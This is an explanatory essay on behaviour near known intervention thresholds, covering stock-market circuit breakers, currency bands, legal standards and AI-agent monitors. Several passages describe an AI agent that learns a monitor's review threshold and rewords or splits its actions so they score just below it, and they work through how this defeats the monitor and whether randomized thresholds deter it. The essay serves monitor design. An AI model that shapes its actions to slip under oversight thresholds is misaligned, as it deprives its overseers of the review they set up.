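# Do Known Intervention Thresholds Change Behavior Near the Threshold?

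## Intervention thresholds and the ways behavior can change near them

An intervention threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which somebody steps in. A stock exchange stops trading when prices fall far enough. A tax office examines firms above a certain size more closely. A company that runs AI agents (programs that act on their own, for example by running commands or sending messages) may have a person check any action that looks suspicious enough. The question here is whether traders, firms and AI agents behave differently just short of a threshold when they know or can work out where it is, and if so, in which direction.

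If a stock index has fallen 6% since yesterday's close and trading halts at 7%, a shareholder who planned to sell some shares this week has a reason to sell in the next few minutes, because after a fall of one more percentage point, selling may be impossible for a while. Another shareholder may expect the halt to bring in buyers and decide not to sell.

An AI agent might work under a monitor that scores each of its actions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (almost certainly harmful) and sends anything above 0.8 to a human reviewer. Suppose the agent is considering a shortcut that would score about 0.85. If it has learned the threshold, it can take the shortcut and accept the review, give up the shortcut, or look for a version that scores 0.78.

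A rule that calls for a halt or review can change what people and agents do even if the halt or review never happens. In markets, circuit breakers pause or restrict trading once a price or index has moved by a set amount. The finance professor Subrahmanyam writes in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, that they "may affect prices even if they are not triggered".

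### What a threshold rule consists of

A threshold rule needs a measured quantity, a threshold and an intervention. In the market example, these are the index's fall since the previous close, 7%, and a halt in trading. In the AI agent example, they are the suspicion score, 0.8, and a human review. The measured quantity is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to observe. Regulators use the size of the fall as a rough sign that the market is running out of buyers, and the agent's operator uses the score as a rough sign of harm. Because these signs are imperfect, a rule can trigger an intervention when nothing is wrong or fail to trigger one when something is.

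Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones, and its scores are informative but far from perfect. With made-up but not outlandish numbers, three possible thresholds might compare like this:

| Threshold | Harmless actions flagged | False-positive rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
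| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5% | 40 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 2% | 70 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 10% | 90 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches 30 more harmful actions but adds 150 false alarms, or five for each additional catch. Lowering it further to 0.6 catches only 20 more and adds 800 false alarms, or forty for each. Because harmful actions are rare, even a small false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags) means reviewers spend most of their time on harmless cases. At 0.6, about eleven in twelve flagged actions are harmless. An operator with few reviewers will choose a high threshold and accept that the monitor misses more harmful actions.

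The table assumes that scores stay the same when the threshold moves, which becomes doubtful once the agent knows the threshold. In the example, 30 of the harmful actions score between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose the agent behind them can lower its scores by 0.1 by rewording a command or splitting a task in two, and that no one does the same for the harmless actions. All 30 then score below 0.8, so the monitor catches 40 harmful actions instead of 70 and still raises 200 false alarms. It misses as many harmful actions as it would have with a threshold of 0.9, with four times as many false alarms.

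### Where circuit breakers came from

Stock markets have the longest public record of thresholds known in advance. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The government appointed a commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady, and in January 1988 this Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) recommended circuit breakers coordinated across the markets for stocks, options and futures. The commission expected a pause in trading to give firms time to settle up and check that everyone was solvent. Traders would also have time to think, and exchanges could publicize how many more sellers than buyers there were, so that bargain hunters could come in. Finally, the commission expected circuit breakers to dispel the "illusion of liquidity", its term for the belief that an investor can always sell a huge amount quickly.

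This last argument concerns behavior short of the threshold. Before the crash, some pension funds had relied on "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fell, which works only if the market can absorb the sales. The commission wanted circuit breakers to be "part of the economic and contractual landscape" before any crisis, so that investors would know the rule and stop relying on sales they could not make. It also recorded the worry that halts "may lock investors in". An investor who fears this may adapt in a less welcome way, by selling early. The commission answered that halts in a violent market are inevitable anyway. Clogged order systems and unplanned closures had already interrupted trading in October 1987, and a planned halt seemed better than a chaotic one.

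In October 1988 the exchanges adopted the first rules, which halted trading for one hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. Because these thresholds were fixed in points, they became easier to reach as the index rose. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the top US financial regulators, reported that 250 points was a fall of about 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, and the first halts under the rules came on October 27 of that year. In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point values with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

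### The kinds of circuit breaker, and the US thresholds now in force

In *Circuit Breakers*, a survey of trading venues around the world in 2016, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues sort circuit breakers into trading halts and price limits. A halt stops all trading for a time, either across the whole market or in a single security. A price limit allows trading only within a set range of prices. Some exchanges reject orders that would trade outside the range. Others start a "volatility interruption", switching from continuous trading to an auction in which orders collect for a while and then trade together at one price. Unlike all of these, a discretionary halt has no fixed threshold for a price to approach, because an exchange official calls it on judgment, for instance before important company news.

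In the United States, the market-wide rule uses the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow. The current thresholds, listed in the investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. If the index had closed at 6,000, they would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Crossing either of the first two halts trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. Crossing the third ends trading for the day, whatever the time. An index that is down 6% is therefore one percentage point from a halt at 3:20 p.m. but 14 percentage points from one at 3:30 p.m.

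These levels date from 2012. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange explains that each of the first two halts can occur only once a day, so after a 7% halt the next threshold is 13%. The filing also gives the times of the four halts of March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which show that traders sometimes have little time to act near a threshold. The index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened on March 16, and within four to six minutes on March 9 and 12. Traders could watch a long approach only on March 18, when prices began to drop at about 10:45 a.m. and reached the threshold at 12:56 p.m.

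Regulators began testing single-stock circuit breakers in June 2010, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, after the "Flash Crash" of May 6, when many prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In May 2012 they approved the present mechanism, called limit up-limit down. It prohibits trades outside a band of 5%, 10% or 20% around a stock's average price over the last five minutes, with wider bands for the lowest-priced stocks. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Market-wide thresholds are fixed from one close to the next, but this band moves with the price, so a stock that falls slowly enough can lose 12% in a day without touching a 5% band.

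A newer rule sets a price limit without an automatic pause. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that US exchanges scheduled overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to begin on the evening of December 6, 2026. For those hours, the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets fixed bands that, for most stocks, reach 20% beyond the day's closing price or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever gives the wider range. A stock at the edge of its band can keep trading within it, although the exchange that lists the stock may still halt trading at its discretion. A holder who fears being unable to sell can still do so at a price limit if a buyer will pay a price within the band, whereas nobody can sell during a halt.

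### Magnet effect, cooling-off effect and bunching

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for a price moving faster toward a trading-halt threshold because traders expect the halt. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets described the mechanism as extra selling pressure from people who want to get out before trading stops. The expectation is essential to the definition, because an index that goes from 6% down to 7% down may just be responding to bad news, in which case it would have done the same without a circuit breaker.

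The cooling-off effect is the opposite tendency, in which price movement slows or reverses as the threshold nears. Regulators also describe the halt itself as a time to cool off, but here the term refers only to the period before the threshold is reached. Sellers might hold back because they expect a calmer market after the pause, or buyers might step in because they think prices have fallen far enough.

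Bunching is an excess of cases just on the safe side of a threshold, compared with what a smooth distribution would give. Suppose a tax office pays special attention to firms with revenue above $1 million, and the distribution of firm sizes suggests there should be about 100 firms in each $10,000 step around that value. If 150 firms report revenue just under $1 million and 50 report revenue just over it, then about 50 firms have probably arranged to stay below the threshold. They may have sold less, or they may have sold the same amount and reported less, and the count can't distinguish between the two. The same ambiguity arises when an AI agent has many scores at 0.79, just below the threshold. The agent may have behaved more carefully, which the operator would count as a success of the monitor, or it may have only made the same conduct look more careful, which would be a failure.

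### Crowds and single agents

Whether to expect a magnet effect or bunching depends largely on who controls the measured quantity. Nobody controls a stock index. Suppose the index is down 6%, trading halts at 7%, and each of a thousand shareholders can push the index down by a thousandth of a percentage point by selling. Each can reason that their own choice will neither cause nor prevent the halt, so they only have to decide whether to sell before it comes. If all thousand sell and no buyers step in, the index reaches 7% down and trading halts, though every one of them might have preferred that it didn't. Buyers may step in, and much of the formal work on markets concerns when they do.

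A taxpayer or an AI agent, by contrast, largely chooses its own measured value. A firm can put off a sale until January, and an agent can pick the version of its plan that scores 0.78. Nothing forces either across the threshold, so they will tend to stop short if the intervention is unwelcome. The intervention then fails to occur when it should. A crowd, however, can be pulled over a threshold that its members would rather avoid, which triggers the intervention sooner or more often than conditions warrant. Someone who applies the lesson of stock markets to AI monitors, or the reverse, is therefore likely to guard against the wrong error.

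The qualifier "largely" is needed because a firm cannot fix its sales to the dollar, and an agent may be unsure how the monitor will score a given action. An unsure agent might keep some distance from the threshold, as formal models of a single agent describe. An agent with no wish to avoid review has no reason to stop short of the threshold. Other cases fall in between. In a thinly traded stock, one determined trader may be able to move the price to the threshold single-handedly, and might even want the halt. Many AI agents sharing one budget of permitted risk, none of which could use it up alone, would be more like the shareholders.

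All of this assumes that those subject to the rule have some idea where the threshold is, and the designer can influence how much they know. If the threshold is published, they know its exact value, as with the 7% fall in the S&P 500. A hidden threshold is fixed but undisclosed, though those subject to it might infer it from past interventions. Clapham and colleagues found that a few exchanges keep the width of their price ranges secret to prevent traders from triggering the mechanism on purpose. A randomized threshold is drawn again for each case or period, by a rule that may itself be public, so an agent scoring 0.79 would sometimes be reviewed and sometimes not.

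## Why a market may speed toward a known trading halt, or slow before it

Circuit breakers rarely halt a whole market, so economists have studied the question largely with models, which let them compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In several of these models, the prospect of a halt makes people sell sooner, while others provide reasons to expect the opposite. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how traders expect a halt to affect them.

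### Selling early to avoid getting stuck

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave the classic account of the magnet effect. It starts with investors who have to trade a certain amount, such as a pension fund that needs cash. A large sale pushes the price down, so the fund normally does better to sell a bit at a time. A circuit breaker makes this riskier, since trading may stop before the fund has sold the rest. The fund therefore sells more now, which moves the price further. If the price is already near the threshold, the extra movement makes a halt more likely.

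A simple example, which is not Subrahmanyam's, shows how much the risk of a halt can matter. Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares over two hours. Every 1,000 shares it sells within an hour lower the price by one cent, and the price recovers before the next hour. Selling everything in the first hour lowers the price by a dollar and costs the fund an average of 50 cents a share, or $50,000. Selling half in each hour costs $25,000.

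Let *p* be the probability that a halt prevents trading in the second hour, and suppose each share left unsold then costs the fund $2. The fund minimizes its expected cost by selling a fraction (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*) of its shares in the first hour. With no risk of a halt, that is one half. At a 20% risk it is two thirds. At 50% the fund sells everything in the first hour, and the price falls by $1 in that hour, compared with 50 cents when there is no risk. The example treats *p* as fixed, but if many funds face the same choice, their extra sales push the price closer to the threshold, which raises *p* and gives each fund a reason to sell even more.

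Subrahmanyam also considered an asset that trades on two markets, a large one and a smaller "satellite", with a circuit breaker that stops both. Some traders then move to the satellite, so volatility and liquidity both fall on the large market and rise on the satellite. If the large exchange looked only at its own prices, it might conclude that the circuit breaker had worked.

Some traders in these models hold back instead of rushing. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam describes his later argument, from 1997, about traders with private information. They would normally place one large order before the news gets out, but with a circuit breaker they place smaller ones to avoid triggering the halt. Because a trader this large partly controls the price, the result resembles bunching more than a magnet effect. The change may cost small investors money, because it widens the gap between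 buying and selling prices on small orders.

### When nobody can adjust their holdings

In Subrahmanyam's model, investors have to trade, for reasons left unspecified. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the magnet effect in a model where investors are free to choose how much stock to hold. The mechanism is easiest to follow in an early version of the paper with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

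The model market has one stock and two groups of investors, each of which acts like a single person. In the main example, an optimist, whose beliefs happen to be correct, owns 90% of the wealth. A pessimist owns the other 10% and expects the stock's underlying value to grow by two percentage points a day less. Each knows the other's view but keeps his own. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock than he could with his own money, and the pessimist bets against the stock. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of their valuations, weighted by wealth, so it stays close to the optimist's. The circuit breaker closes the stock market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5% from where it started.

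An investor who has borrowed to buy stock can normally sell as the price falls, before the debt exceeds the stock's value, but cannot sell during a halt. Since the investors in the model will not accept any risk of ruin, the optimist must be free of debt by the time trading stops. The pessimist then has no one to lend to and must hold all his wealth in the stock he was betting against, which he will do only at a price he considers fair. The pessimist alone therefore sets the price at the threshold, however small his share of the wealth.

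Suppose the halt comes a quarter of the way through the day, when the optimist thinks the stock is worth $100. The pessimist, who expects slower growth over the rest of the day, values it at about $98.50. Without a circuit breaker the price would be much nearer $100, but at the threshold it has to equal the pessimist's valuation. Chen and colleagues calculated that the circuit breaker lowers the price by up to 1.2% at this time of day. Three quarters of the way through the day, when a halt would lock investors in for only a short time, it lowers the price by at most 0.3%.

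These amounts are small, but the effect on volatility is larger. Investors foresee the drop, so the price is already somewhat lower before it reaches the threshold, and this discount grows as the threshold nears. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a halt has become more likely. Early in the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, about twice what it would be without a circuit breaker, so a 1% fall in the stock's underlying value lowers the price by about 2%.

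The optimist's own trading contributes to this. He normally buys more as the stock gets cheaper, but close to the threshold the growing risk outweighs the lower price and he starts to sell. Chen and colleagues call this a form of "self-predatory" trading.

In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues report that trading activity also jumps near the threshold and that returns become more negatively skewed, meaning that large falls become more likely relative to equally large rises. The skew fits the pattern in volatility, because news moves the price even more after a further fall and less after a recovery.

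To isolate the magnet effect, Chen and colleagues compared the probability of reaching the threshold within a given time with and without the circuit breaker. The two probabilities are almost equal when the price is far from the threshold. The gap generally widens as the price falls, then closes just above the threshold, where the price is nearly certain to reach it either way. A regulator who chooses a threshold by counting how often prices fell that far when the market had no circuit breaker will therefore expect too few halts.

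The magnet effect also depends on whether the threshold is above or below the current price. When a halt follows a large rise instead of a large fall, the circuit breaker has a cooling-off effect, making the price less likely to reach the threshold. The likely reason is that the prospect of being unable to trade makes the stock less attractive in both cases. This lowers the price, moving it closer to a threshold below it but further from one above it.

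A circuit breaker that creates a magnet effect can still do more good than harm. Chen and colleagues found that overall welfare can rise or fall, depending on why people trade. A halt hurts people who trade mainly to share risk, because it interferes with their ability to do so. If people trade mainly because some of them hold irrational beliefs, a halt can help by limiting how much those investors lose on their mistakes.

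Chen recommends setting the threshold in relation to the market's normal volatility, because a tight threshold in a volatile market would repeatedly set off the amplification, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. According to the article, data on US stock-index futures broadly agree with the model. But in the 2017 example, a halt lasts until the end of the day, whereas the US halt at 7% lasts 15 minutes. The discount would probably be smaller for a short pause, because it shrinks when less of the day remains.

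### Volatility triggers and market runs

Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, derived a magnet effect in a more general setting. In their model the price moves at random, but it is also affected by investors' estimate of the probability of a halt. That probability depends in turn on the price, so the equations for both have to be solved together. In the solution, volatility rises before the price reaches the threshold, and the circuit breaker attracts the price.

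They then replaced the price threshold with a volatility threshold, so that trading stops when the price moves too violently instead of too far. This reduced the unwanted rise in volatility. The result isn't obvious, because a rush to sell makes prices more volatile and could trigger this kind of halt too. One possible explanation is that a slow, steady fall no longer brings a halt closer, so investors have less reason to start rushing.

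Traders in all these models fear the halt, but *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) studies a market run, in which investors fear each other's selling. They may all need cash at the same time, either now or later. If the need comes later, everyone will sell at once and the last to sell will get the worst prices. Some therefore sell now, before they know whether they will need the money. This "upfront trading" is wasteful if the need never arises.

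A halt could prevent panic selling, but a regulator may be unable to tell frightened sellers from those who need cash today. The best threshold depends on which group is more common. When an immediate need for cash is likely, the threshold should be far away so that people can sell. When a future need is moderately likely, a close threshold prevents a lot of needless selling. But when a future need is unlikely but possible, a close threshold can backfire, because it limits how much people can lose by selling early and so makes early selling more attractive. Bongaerts and colleagues see China's failed circuit breaker, which the authorities suspended within days in January 2016, as consistent with this last case.

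In an earlier paper with the same title, Draus and Van Achter (2012) had worked out four possible outcomes for a similar market with an early and a late trading period:

| Threshold | Expected loss from a sudden need for cash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very far away | Any | Trading never stops, so a run can happen just as it would without a circuit breaker |
| Close, given how much sales move the price | Small | Early sales do not cause a halt but a later rush would, so some people sell earlier than they otherwise would |
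| In between | Large | Early selling causes a halt, and people end up selling only if they need cash |
| Very close | Large | Trading stops in both periods, even for people who need cash |

A circuit breaker can worsen early selling in one market and stop a run in another, even though investors have the same motives in both. The best outcome, in which only people who need cash sell, is possible only with a particular combination of threshold, expected loss and price response. A regulator would have to estimate the last two in advance.

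### Reasons a known intervention might steady prices

The commission that proposed circuit breakers after the 1987 crash hoped that a halt would draw in bargain hunters. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) explained why these buyers might stay away without one. Traders have to place orders without all the information they want, and in a fast-moving market a buyer may pay a price quite different from the one on the screen. When a wave of selling is large enough, this risk keeps buyers away even if they think stocks are cheap, and prices fall further than they need to. A halt can supply some of the missing information and help the market absorb the sales.

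According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a halt also helps people who bought stocks with borrowed money. When prices fall, their brokers demand more cash and sell the stocks if it does not arrive. A halt gives these investors time to find the cash, so fewer sales are forced. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 1999) credits the economist Albert Kyle with the idea that a halt may also protect investors who know less than others. In the computer simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a halt limits large price swings because bursts of mistaken orders and automatic "stop-loss" sales partly subside while trading is closed.

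The benefits of a halt can slow a price beforehand only if people act on them in advance. A buyer who knows that a halt will limit the damage may buy when the market is down 6%. But the same buyer may prefer to wait until trading reopens in better order, which leaves fewer buyers before the halt, just as others hurry to sell. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, models that follow the price close to the threshold tend to show a magnet effect.

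Currency markets supply a well-known model in which a threshold does steady the price beforehand. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman described a central bank that promises to keep its exchange rate within a band, or "target zone", and intervenes in the market whenever the rate reaches an edge. In simplified form, the exchange rate *s* is

*s* = *f* + *γ* × (expected change in *s*),

where *f* stands for fundamentals such as the money supply, and *γ* measures how strongly expectations affect the rate. In the middle of the band, traders expect no change on average, so *s* equals *f*. Near the upper edge, the rate can still fall, but the bank will not let it rise much further. Traders therefore expect it to fall on average, and this expectation alone keeps the rate below *f* before the bank has done anything. The closer the rate gets to the edge, the less it responds to fundamentals, and at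 the edge itself a small change in *f* has no effect. In the 2017 example of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the price responds about twice as strongly as usual at the threshold.

Krugman's model fitted the evidence poorly. If rates move slowly near the edges, they should spend much of their time there, but economists who examined European currencies in the 1980s found them mostly near the middle of their bands. Central banks often intervened long before a currency reached the edge. Traders also had good reason to doubt the bands would last, since governments had moved them several times. Once traders expect a central bank to give up, they sell a currency near the weak edge of its band instead of buying it. In September 1992 speculators sold the pound and the lira so heavily that Britain and Italy left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, the system of bands that most members of the European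 Community had joined. In August 1993 the remaining members widened most of their bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side.

### Which assumptions decide the direction

Traders know the thresholds at which Krugman's central bank and a stock exchange act, and they anticipate both interventions. Near the weak edge of a credible currency band, holders of the currency expect the bank to support its price, whereas stockholders near a trading halt expect to lose the chance to sell. If traders stop believing in the band, the currency holders' position starts to resemble the stockholders'.

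How much an investor stands to lose by being stuck in a halt depends on how long the halt lasts, how much the investor has borrowed and whether there is another market to sell in. An investor with no debts who planned to keep the stock for ten years loses almost nothing in a 15-minute halt. A heavily indebted fund may lose a great deal and is likely to be among the first to sell. A magnet effect should therefore be strongest where halts are long and many investors have borrowed.

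What people learn during the halt also matters. Investors in Chen and colleagues' model already know each other's views, so they learn nothing about those views from a pause. In Greenwald and Stein's model, buyers lack information that they can get during a pause. Which model is more realistic may vary from one crash to the next. Fifteen minutes may be enough to find out that a computer error caused the fall, but investors will know little more about the onset of a pandemic when trading reopens.

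### Laboratory markets with and without halts

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which no stock exchange can do. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine such markets in a study published in 2001. The 72 traders, eight per market, were nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech. They traded certificates that paid uncertain dividends, in periods of up to three minutes.

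Three markets had no circuit breaker. In three others, a halt lasted 30 seconds, and in the remaining three it ended trading for the rest of the period. Once the price had moved more than 5% from a reference value, the experimenters drew a card that gave a 50% chance of a halt, and from 10% onward the chance was 90%.

People traded faster when a halt would end the period, making 0.043 trades per second while the market was open, compared with 0.031 in both of the other groups. The difference came mainly from periods in which two of the eight traders had inside information about the dividend. One participant wrote that they "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". Nobody who faced 30-second halts reported trading earlier because of them, which fits the idea that traders fear a short pause less than a closure.

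However, prices strayed no further from the certificates' value than in the other markets. The experiment thus supports Subrahmanyam's claim that people bring trades forward, but gives little support to the claim that this disturbs prices. It measured the pace of trading over whole periods, so it cannot show whether people traded faster as the price neared a threshold.

The pattern did not clearly repeat when Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002) ran another nine markets with 72 traders for *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*. The traders knew only that there was a 50% chance in each period that two of them had inside information. Circuit breakers had no significant effect on the pace of trading. But in later periods when nobody had inside information, 52% of trades in markets with 30-second halts took place at prices at least 10% away from the certificates'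 expected value, compared with 11% in markets that closed after a halt and 5% in markets with no circuit breaker. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave people time to convince themselves that others knew something they didn't.

In the working paper *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (New York University Abu Dhabi, 2018), Magnani and Munro created market runs in the laboratory to test whether a halt helps people by giving them time to learn. Their 80 participants, undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 55 rounds in groups of four. Everyone started a round with one asset and chose only when, if ever, to sell it. The first to sell received 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. Each round ended at a random moment, after 32 seconds on average. Half the time, everyone who still had the asset then received 20 points. Otherwise, they had to sell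 at the remaining prices.

Every four seconds, the players saw a good or bad signal about how the game would end. The signals were right 67.5% of the time in some sessions and only 53% in others. In sessions with a circuit breaker, if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of another's sale, the market froze for ten seconds, long enough for two more signals. Starting from even odds, two bad signals raise the probability of a forced sale to 81% when signals are 67.5% accurate, but only to 56% when they are 53% accurate.

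The group does best if everyone waits until the end, but each player can gain by selling before the others. If the probability of a forced sale is 80%, waiting along with everyone else is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points on average, the same as the first seller gets. Magnani and Munro calculated that players who don't mind risk should start selling when that probability is between 67% and 80%. Without a circuit breaker, the first sale came earlier than that, at about 58% with clear signals and 52% with noisy ones.

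Adding the circuit breaker did not significantly change these probabilities. With noisy signals, it brought the first sale forward by about three seconds and lowered players' share of the possible payoff by 5.6 percentage points. With clear signals, the timing hardly changed and players' share rose by 6.7 points. The earlier sales are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because players had no falling price to watch as it neared a threshold. The rule could block only the second seller, so players may have raced to be first. The loss with noisy signals also faded with practice, shrinking to 2.4 points in the second half of the rounds, when it was no longer statistically significant. The gain with clear signals remained.

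## How close one agent goes to a threshold that is known, hidden or random

In a market run, traders have to guess what other traders will do. An agent that controls its own measured value has an easier problem, because it only has to work out where the threshold is and how bad crossing it would be.

### Three thresholds with the same average

Suppose an agent chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1, which measures how far it takes some activity that someone else wants to restrain. It might stand for the speed of a car, the pollution from a factory or the suspicion score of an AI agent's shortcut. The agent gains *x*. If *x* is greater than the threshold *t*, an intervention follows and the agent loses *L*, which is 0.7 to begin with. Its expected payoff is

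*x* − 0.7 × (probability that *t* is below *x*).

If the agent knows that *t* is 0.6, it can stop there and keep 0.6. If it goes any further, it loses 0.7, so its best option past the threshold is to go all the way to 1, which leaves it with 0.3. It therefore stops at 0.6.

Now suppose the operator draws *t* at random between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, and the agent knows the range but not the draw. The agent can safely go to 0.4. Going on to 0.5 would gain it another 0.1, but a quarter of the possible thresholds lie in between, so it would lose 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 on average. Each further step of 0.1 has the same expected net loss of 0.075, which brings the expected payoff down to 0.1 at 0.8. Beyond 0.8 the intervention is certain and the payoff rises again, but only to 0.3, so the agent does best by stopping at 0.4.

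If the range is 0.2 to 1.0 instead, a step of 0.1 passes only an eighth of the possible thresholds. The agent gains 0.1 from the step and loses 0.0875 on average, so it keeps going until it reaches 1.

| Threshold | Payoff at the highest safe *x* | Payoff at *x* = 1 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Random, 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Random, 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

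The average threshold is 0.6 in every row. The agent becomes more cautious when the threshold is drawn at random from the narrow range, but ignores it when the range is wide.

With evenly spread thresholds the agent never stops partway through the range, so its choice comes down to whether the lowest possible threshold is above 1 − *L*. The penalty therefore matters as much as the spread:

| Penalty *L* | Choice if *t* is known to be 0.6 | Choice if *t* is random, 0.4 to 0.8 | Choice if *t* is random, 0.2 to 1.0 |
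|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that dislikes risk makes exactly the same choices here as a risk-neutral one, so it is no easier to deter. Going to 1.0 involves no risk because the intervention is certain, and the agent weighs the penalty against what it gains by going there.

A stricter threshold can also backfire. If the operator lowers the narrow range by 0.15, to between 0.25 and 0.65, the agent can keep only 0.25 by playing safe, and with a penalty of 0.7 it now prefers 1.0.

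### Uncertain legal standards

Courts often judge people by standards such as "reasonable care", whose exact meaning becomes clear only after the fact. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a defendant choosing how to behave before knowing where the court will set the standard. Uncertainty weakens the defendant's reason to take care because the court may be lenient, but it also strengthens that reason because each bit of extra care lowers the chance of having to pay at all. Defendants may therefore take more or less care than they should. Economists now usually cite the pair's 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, for this result.

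Calfee and Craswell showed that even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction when setting a standard, defendants may take too much care or too little, much as the agent above does when the average threshold stays at 0.6. This refutes the legal scholar Richard Posner's suggestion that such errors affect incentives only if they are biased.

They also corrected a traditional piece of advice about fines, which is to divide the harm done by the probability of punishment. When people can choose how far to go, and everyone found guilty pays the same amount, the right fine is

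(extra harm from going slightly further) / (extra probability of a fine from going slightly further).

In the worked example, the agent's gain from a small step further equals the size of the step. The fine that just cancels this gain is 0.4 for the narrow range and 0.8 for the wide one, so a fine of 0.7 is more than enough for the narrow range but too little for the wide one. However, the formula considers only small steps. A fine of 0.5 makes each small step into the narrow range unprofitable, yet the agent still does better by jumping straight to 1.0.

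The effect of a random threshold also depends on how the penalty grows. Some legal rules charge defendants only for the harm they did beyond what the standard allowed. Calfee and Craswell found that under such rules uncertainty always makes people less careful, because barely crossing the line adds almost nothing to what they owe. Suppose the agent loses 1.25 for every unit by which *x* exceeds *t*, instead of the flat 0.7. If it knows the threshold is 0.6, it still stops there. If the threshold is random between 0.4 and 0.8, going slightly further is worthwhile as long as the chance of already being over it is below 80%, so the agent goes to 0.72. Under the flat penalty, the same range made it retreat to 0.4, because crossing the threshold brought a sudden loss.

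Uncertainty also makes the agent worse off even when it hardly changes its behavior. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use this to explain why large corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favorable ones in exchange. The agent facing the narrow range ends up with 0.4, so it too would prefer a less favorable but published threshold, such as 0.45.

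A published threshold of 0.4 restrains the agent just as much as the narrow range does, but one reason to randomize is that the published threshold would cause more false alarms. Suppose the monitor also gives harmless actions scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and nobody adjusts those actions. A published threshold of 0.4 would flag them all, while the random threshold would flag only half on average. But the random threshold would also miss half of the harmful actions in that range by agents who ignore the threshold.

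*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) considers a related choice, whether to announce where police will patrol, as a metaphor for school exams. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that police can patrol two miles of a ten-mile road and that speeding is worth $30 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $100 and the patrols are secret, the driver expects to pay $20 a mile and speeds everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, the driver slows down for those two miles. If the fine is $200, a driver who speeds under secret patrols expects to pay $40 a mile, so drivers slow down along the whole road, while announced patrols still slow them for only two miles.

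Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what the test will cover when learning takes students a lot of effort. Enforcement that is weak relative to the temptation deters more when people know where it will apply. The table above shows the same pattern at a penalty of 0.5, where the agent respects the known threshold but ignores both random ones.

### Keeping a margin when the score is noisy

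So far the agent has known its own score exactly. In practice, a monitor may score the same action differently each time, and instruments that measure pollution or speed have errors. Suppose the operator publishes a threshold of 0.6, but the monitor adds a random error to *x* that is equally likely to be anything from −0.2 to +0.2. The monitor then flags the agent as often as it would with perfect scores and a threshold drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent again retreats to 0.4. Calfee and Craswell point out the same equivalence between a court that sets an unpredictable standard and one that applies a clear standard to badly measured conduct.

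Small errors are usually more common than large ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the agent keeps a margin below the threshold, which it widens until a little more restraint would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. For a standard deviation *σ* and a penalty of 0.7, the margin *m* satisfies

0.7 × *φ*(*m*/*σ*)/*σ* = 1,

where *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution. The results are:

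| Standard deviation of the error | Agent's choice of *x* | Margin below 0.6 | Chance that the monitor flags the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | None | 98% |

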